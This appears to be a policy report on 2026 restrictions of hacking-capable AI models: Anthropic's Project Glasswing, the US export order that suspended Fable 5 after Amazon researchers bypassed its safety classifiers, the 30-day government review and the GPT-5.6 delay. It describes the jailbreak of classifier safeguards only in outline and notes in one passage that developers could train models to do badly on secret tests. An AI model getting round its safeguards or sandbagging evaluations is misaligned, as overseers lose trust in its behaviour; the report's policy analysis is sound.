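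With monitoring, officials don't have to restrict harmless models just because they cross a crude threshold. But monitoring is slow, and the NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Open models are usually only months behind closed ones, so officials would have only that long to notice a new danger, agree that it was serious and act on it. They would have a much better chance if they chose the tests and responses before the closed model came out.

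## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: limited release and an 18-day export control

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model to selected users because it was so good at hacking. Nine weeks later it released a successor to the public, and three days after that the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the successor off. Neither restriction had an end date when it began.

### Project Glasswing

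Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before long and feared that some would be less careful, so it wanted the people who maintain the most widely used software to have the model first.

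Anthropic listed itself as one of the 12 launch partners. Most of the others were large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

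Anthropic set no date for wider access. It expected the work to go on for many months and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Before it could offer models of the same class to everyone, it had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them out on a less dangerous model. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview itself.

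On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecasts that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. About ten weeks later, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. One company's result on one test doesn't refute the forecast, but a defender who had planned on at least six months would not have been ready.

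### What the partners found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The update gives no total of how many of the partners' flaws had been repaired.

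Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and then had to check the results, report them and wait for fixes.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
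| Known repairs | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because maintainers asked for them that way. Maintainers had repaired about one in seven of the reported flaws. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced repairs, but it also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

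By November the share of flaws repaired was about one in eight, though that figure also covers minor flaws and flaws that other models found. Maintainers had repaired several hundred more flaws by then, but the backlog had grown much faster. If Anthropic had waited for them to finish before releasing anything similar, it still could not have released it.

Companies can repair flaws faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Defenders could therefore do much useful work without the restricted model. Open-source projects lacked people to check and repair flaws more than they lacked models to find them.

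### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking removed. (The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the April model Mythos 5, but that was Mythos Preview.)

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each conversation for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request that involves hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or that looks like an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. After nine weeks, the public could use nearly everything the new model could do, but the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict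 its predecessor remained restricted, still with no end date.

Anthropic itself decided that its condition for release had been met. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it judged that its own were strong enough. It had evidence for this. It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic had not said in advance what result would be good enough. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the condition had been met that week or Anthropic had relaxed it.

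Anthropic told US officials about the release several times beforehand and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

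### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

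At 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The caller cited a threat to national security without giving details. The written order arrived nearly three hours after that deadline, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect at once, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

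Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they lived, including its own employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. According to HSF Kramer, it later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship information. If that lets Anthropic separate users by citizenship, a similar order might not have to interrupt service for Americans in future.

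The order applied only to Anthropic. The Commerce Department can use what lawyers call an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

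Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the control. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers the use of both powers novel. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely was not an export. The 2025 rule on model weights had not restricted such use either, but the June letter treated it as an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued over the letter.

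The letter required a licence "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction therefore had no end or renewal date. An inventor under a patent secrecy order gets a yearly review, though it rarely helps. Anthropic could apply for licences, but only the department could grant them or lift the restriction.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say in an ordinary licence application. Skipping that review lets the government act within hours, which is useful in an emergency. But it also meant that no other department had to agree that the danger was real, or had a formal role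 in deciding when it was over.

### Partial approval, withdrawal and terms

The government first loosened the order after 14 days, on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, but kept the right to change the list at any time. His letter appears in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

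Mythos 5, the version without safeguards against hacking, came back first. Its safety depends on who uses it, and the government could check a list of about 100 organisations. Fable 5 was for hundreds of millions of people whom nobody could vet, so its safety depended on the safeguards that officials no longer trusted.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. He based the decision on the export bureau's assessment of the current risk that the two models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable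 5, clearing the model’s return*.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises had no end date, so they may affect the company for much longer than the order did.

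Some users also had to wait after the order ended. On 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved four days earlier, and it was still working with the government to restore access for other American partners and all foreign ones. It no longer legally needed a licence to serve them. But a company that has lost two products in an afternoon has good reason to ask the government before it acts, so the government can keep some influence over access without a formal restriction.

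It is unclear why the government ended the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the day after it was issued that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The new classifier fits that condition. But some officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide. If the government had held to that standard, the order might never have ended. Industry criticism and worries about foreign competition may also have contributed, though The Next Web notes that this is commentators' analysis, not the official explanation.

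### Whether the order withheld anything

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique had produced nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. It tested this by giving weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found and Amazon had reported. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

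If the results are right, blocking Fable 5 did nothing to keep those findings from attackers, who could download Kimi K2.7 and get the same help. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its word alone is not enough, but some outsiders supported it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

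The government's case focused on what the bypass could lead to. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). An official also told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, Anthropic's comparison misses the point, because a bypass shows that the safeguards don't work even if the person using it gains little.

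Both sides could be right about the facts, because the technique may have produced only routine results in Amazon's report and still have been a first step towards something worse. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability of that kind and only got through requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a precaution. The government's evidence reached the public mainly through unnamed officials, so outsiders could not check it. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this technique. The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expected somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

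The administration and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company refused to act. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials believed they had proof and urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. The administration described the export controls as a last resort. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

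If officials sincerely believed that the public could now reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities, pausing first and investigating afterwards was defensible. A developer can switch a hosted model back on, so users lose some weeks of access if the pause proves unnecessary, while delaying a necessary pause could let attackers do permanent damage. That argument supports a short pause with a date for a decision much more than it supports an order that gave no details and could have lasted indefinitely. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

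The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no safeguards against hacking to bypass because Anthropic had deliberately removed them. Part of the government's concern was probably about who had access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and added about 50 more after the government had approved the list. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Lutnick's letter also identified the risk as foreign military intelligence services obtaining the models.

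Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address that concern. There is no good evidence that any open model matched Mythos 5 at hacking in June, so keeping it from a foreign intelligence service could have been useful. But the order was very broad, and it also cut off American companies that were using Mythos 5 to fix their own software. They were without it for at least 14 days, about a tenth of the four to five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3's release. It is unclear how much work they lost, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and some partners may still have been using Mythos Preview, which Mythos 5 had replaced three days before the order.

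The episode also shows a difficulty with rules that end a restriction once an equal model is public. Anthropic compared what a bypassed Fable 5 had done with what other models could do, and found no difference. A comparison of whole models, like the one in the European code of practice, would have put Fable 5 well ahead of anything the public could download. Anthropic's comparison is better for deciding how urgently to respond to a bypass, while comparing whole models is better for deciding how carefully to guard the model.

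Anthropic has since proposed making the first comparison a routine step. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find out about it. Amazon's technique would presumably score very low on the first measure. With such a scale, governments and companies could agree on a standard before the next emergency. But companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge their products, and a score can cover only what testers have managed to do with a jailbreak so far.

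### End dates in later limited releases

Anthropic and Google both later released models to selected users first, and neither set a fixed date for ending the restriction. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and repair software flaws. Google offered it only to governments and trusted partners and said access would expand over time. Google published no general release date or criteria for choosing partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

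In September, Google set up Fairwind, a standing programme for such releases. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access for governments and trusted partners. On 30 September, Google released its new general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected cybersecurity partners in the programme. Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams, and forbids partners to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google said that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, but gave no date. The timing depended on when Google was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026).

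Google was satisfied after about two weeks. In October it opened Argon to businesses, developers and paying subscribers worldwide, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Users of the free version of Gemini still had to wait, probably more because of the cost of running the model than for safety, since a criminal can buy a subscription.

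| Model | Limited release began (2026) | What the developer said about wider access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | no general release planned; similar models to follow once safeguards were ready | Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked, after 9 weeks |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | access to expand, no date | its successor Mythos 5.1 also went only to vetted organisations |
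| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | access to expand over time, no date | not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | when Google judged it robust enough | paying users after about 2 weeks |

Anthropic has kept access limited from one model to the next. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1 as still restricted to a small set of vetted organisations. In October the company began moving Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join, including those at organisations Anthropic didn't think to invite in April, so the lack of an end date for the restrictions is less of a problem for defenders who qualify.

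Google's two-week delay in releasing Argon to all subscribers gave the company time to finish testing but left defenders very little time to prepare. Open-source maintainers needed about two weeks on average to repair a single serious flaw found with Mythos Preview, so Argon's first users could not have repaired much before all other subscribers got the model.

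## The 30-day US review before release, and the delay of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler process for models that are good at hacking. Under the order, the government invites developers to show it such a model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations get it. Officials finished the detailed rules two months later and have refused to publish them. The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the one outsiders can follow most closely, happened before those rules were ready.

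### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

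Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, which it can do while the model is still under development. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but nobody has a right to see one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and judge each model against it. The order is clear only about the director setting the standard, but it doesn't name anyone else to judge the models.

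If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it before the public does. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which is therefore misleading. For example, a developer could follow the order and give a model to officials on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to the public in mid-November, about ten weeks after officials got it.

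The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for who gets it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article about a lawsuit over the rules, reports that officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists that the Office of the National Cyber Director had received, and wrote to AI companies to say which partners they had cleared.

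The order also says that its section on these reviews does not authorise a compulsory licence or government clearance for new models. Officials keep all their other powers, however, and the Commerce Department soon used export law against Fable 5. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue under the order to stop them. It could presumably cut off the access it had volunteered.

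### Ninety days, 14 or 30

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and the order he signed 12 days later allowed 30 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order had barely changed. The other notable change was to give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a consulting role.

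The order doesn't explain why it sets the period at 30 days, which looks like a compromise. That is probably long enough for a basic test of hacking ability. British and American government testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within 11 days of Moonshot AI opening the model to users. It is harder to find out whether a safeguard will withstand months of attempts to break it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

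Thirty days is much too short to fix the flaws a strong model finds. Open-source maintainers were already far behind on flaws Anthropic had reported, and they can't start on new ones while only the government has the model, unless officials pass the findings on. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and it could pass the findings to maintainers.

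A longer review would also hurt defenders, because AISI estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If a developer held a finished model back for 90 days while open developers kept working, an open model could match it one to four months after general release, compared with three to six months after a 30-day hold. This is close to the worst case, because open developers learn partly from closed models they can use, so a delay probably slows them too. Even so, a 90-day hold is hard to justify unless officials or partners do something useful with the time.

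### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

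A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order, and officials had been able to preview the model. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

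OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June and gave the government the participating partners' names. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That went further than the order, which describes the government and the developer choosing partners together.

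Altman politely objected to the process, but did not publicly dispute that the model was dangerous enough to need a check. He told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work with officials and other companies on something more sustainable. In public he called it "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but said that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could.

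In the memo, he had hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview began (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The 13-day delay was separate from the order's 30-day review. It came after officials had already seen the model, during the period when only trusted partners had it, and the order does not limit that period. OpenAI had no published deadline to hold the government to, and there was no published standard for when officials should be satisfied. The wait seems to have been short because of goodwill and how quickly the agencies worked.

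It is hard to say what the delay achieved, because there is no public account of what officials tested during those 13 days, whether they found a problem, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The delay was worthwhile if they caught a serious fault in the safeguards. Otherwise, businesses and defenders outside the approved list waited for nothing, and until 1 July they couldn't use Fable 5 either.

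OpenAI later put its Astra model through the government's review as well. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman called the process productive and said it wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it". He was more positive about this review than about the GPT-5.6 arrangement, though a company that needs the government's cooperation for its next release has reason to praise the process.

### The August framework

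The White House finished the voluntary framework, its rules for the reviews, by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings.

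Axios' *Scoop* reports the following:

- The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either of those conditions.
- Nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are out.
- During the 30 days, the models sit in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees have limited access to the model during the review.
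- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more relevant, because later training can change a model's abilities. But a company with a nearly finished product loses more by waiting than one that is still training, so the request makes the review more likely to delay a launch.

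The reported definition doesn't quite match the order, which uses a threshold of hacking ability. The framework apparently also requires a model to be closed and state of the art. If officials take "state of the art" literally, a model could soon drop out of the framework as better ones appear, even if it is still just as good at hacking.

"Employees" is ambiguous too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework covers companies' internal use of models before release, which many earlier proposals missed. AI companies use their best models to write code and do research, so a month of restricted use could slow work on the next model.

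The strangest part of the design is that it leaves out open models. A review before publication would be worth more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. The practical argument for leaving them out is that the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for tests by the NSA. But that argument doesn't apply to American companies that plan to publish weights. Some developers who work with open weights told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

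The public also can't tell when the 30 days begin. They could begin when a developer first asks for a decision, when officials decide that the model is covered, or when officials get working access to it. A developer that retrains its model halfway through to fix a problem might have to start again. It is also unclear what happens on day 30 if only some of the officials are satisfied.

In a letter dated 3 August 2026 and posted on the U.S. Senate website, five senators asked the administration about many of these gaps. They asked whether a company gets notice of a concern, how long officials have to decide, whether the company can respond with technical evidence, and whether it can appeal. They also asked for the criteria for lifting a restriction, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that is unacceptable in itself. The reported details of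 the framework don't cover any of these points.

### Attempts to get the framework published

The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The White House decided not to publish it, so companies outside the process would not see it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

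On 7 August, the legal group Protect Democracy asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds. It sued on 1 September, arguing that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide on related legislation (Protect Democracy, 2026). Two weeks later, it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

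The government replied on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. According to Bot Mutiny, it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a seven-page draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming cleared partners, dated from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest message is dated a day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before the finished framework, so officials were clearing partners while they were still writing the rules.

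The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of internal advice as grounds for withholding the framework. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information. Yet when Axios asked about publication in August, a White House official had told it, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Perhaps an official classified the document later, or only part of it is classified. Either way, the default classification period of ten years would seem too long for instructions about reviewing models that are out of date within a year.

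By early December there was no sign that the government had published or changed the framework, or that a court had ruled on the government's grounds for withholding it. On 29 September, six companies made a separate agreement with the administration, a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither account mentions any change to the 30-day review.

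### Should the tests be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers can train a model to do well on known questions, or to do badly on them if a high score brings a review. A realistic hacking test might also contain unfixed security flaws or show which attack methods the NSA knows about. The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

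A column in Semafor argues that the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would keep such work private anyway. If so, the agency doing the testing has an interest in the result. The NSA might prefer to keep some of the flaws that a new model finds for its own use, while the public would be better off if they were fixed quickly.

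Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no outside experts check the NSA's standard or its results. It proposes that research centres that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models in secure facilities, while federal agencies still make the final decision. It doesn't propose publishing the tests. These centres don't take money from the developers they would assess. But several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. They would also need time to do the assessments, and a 30-day review leaves little.

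The government can sometimes publish results without revealing the test. The assessment of Kimi K3, for example, helped defenders without revealing the answers. A short public notice after each review could do something similar. To protect the developer's plans, the notice for a closed model might have to wait until release.

### Should the rules be secret?

Keeping the rules themselves secret is much harder to defend. An attacker would learn nothing useful from a rule about when the 30 days start, who makes the decision or how a developer can object. The official told Axios that the government didn't have to publish the framework, but gave no reason for keeping it secret.

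Parts of the document may deserve protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, so it makes sense to hide the storage arrangements. Whether to hide the names of trusted partners is more debatable. A list would show thieves which organisations have early access to a powerful model, and the government says it would reveal confidential customer information. But Anthropic itself named its main launch partners for Mythos Preview, so developers don't always consider the risk too great.

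A coalition of 28 organisations accepted this distinction in an open letter on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. But the October reply stated that no part of the records could reasonably be separated out and released, which is difficult to believe of an entire seven-page set of procedures.

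The coalition also argued that secrecy favours the largest AI companies. Three of them had helped shape the draft, while smaller developers could not read the final version. Many of those developers have no model that would be covered today, so they may lose little for now. They would lose more if customers began to treat a completed review as a mark of approval, because an open-weight developer apparently couldn't get one. But as Nolan notes, a smaller company outside the framework also avoids the delay. The White House official said in August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That partly addresses the complaint about consultation, but it doesn't help a company that wasn't invited.

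The senators say secret rules could also push customers towards foreign models. A hospital or bank that can't predict whether it will keep access to an American model has some reason to choose an open Chinese one that nobody can switch off. The senators mention a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. The worry is plausible without that example, and publishing the rules would be an easy way to reduce it.

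### Is the review really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It says the export order on Fable 5, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together amount to a licence, though no single step does. OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government forced a competitor to switch off its best model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used much the same phrase as the Center, so the criticism comes from more than one political side.

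The administration's answer is in the order, which disclaims any licensing power and calls the framework voluntary. Axios' source also denied that the administration was becoming stricter, and said this was simply what happened with models of that calibre. The timing gives this view some support, because OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the Fable 5 order, so fear of similar treatment can't be the only reason it cooperated.

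On the available evidence, OpenAI could legally refuse the voluntary review but had little practical freedom to do so. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that taking part might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that declined would risk official scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Fable 5 order then showed what such scrutiny could lead to.

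The think tank worries more about favouritism. It imagines the government secretly naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or holding up one company's model while a rival's goes through. It offers no evidence that officials have done either, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such favouritism while the partner lists, standards and results are all secret.

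The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and says the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. A formal licence might suit developers better than the present arrangement in one respect, because a company could try to challenge an agency's refusal to grant it. When a company agrees to a government request to wait, there may be no decision to appeal.

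## The cryptographic findings withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, but the secret here is the finding itself, and researchers or models elsewhere may discover the same thing.

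### What the companies disclosed

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated set up a secure connection, and lets a phone check that an update came from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older methods, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different mathematics. Organisations were already switching to them before the companies' announcement.

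OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in their joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. No single manufacturer can fix them the way it could fix a programming mistake in its own product. NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government promptly and have consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

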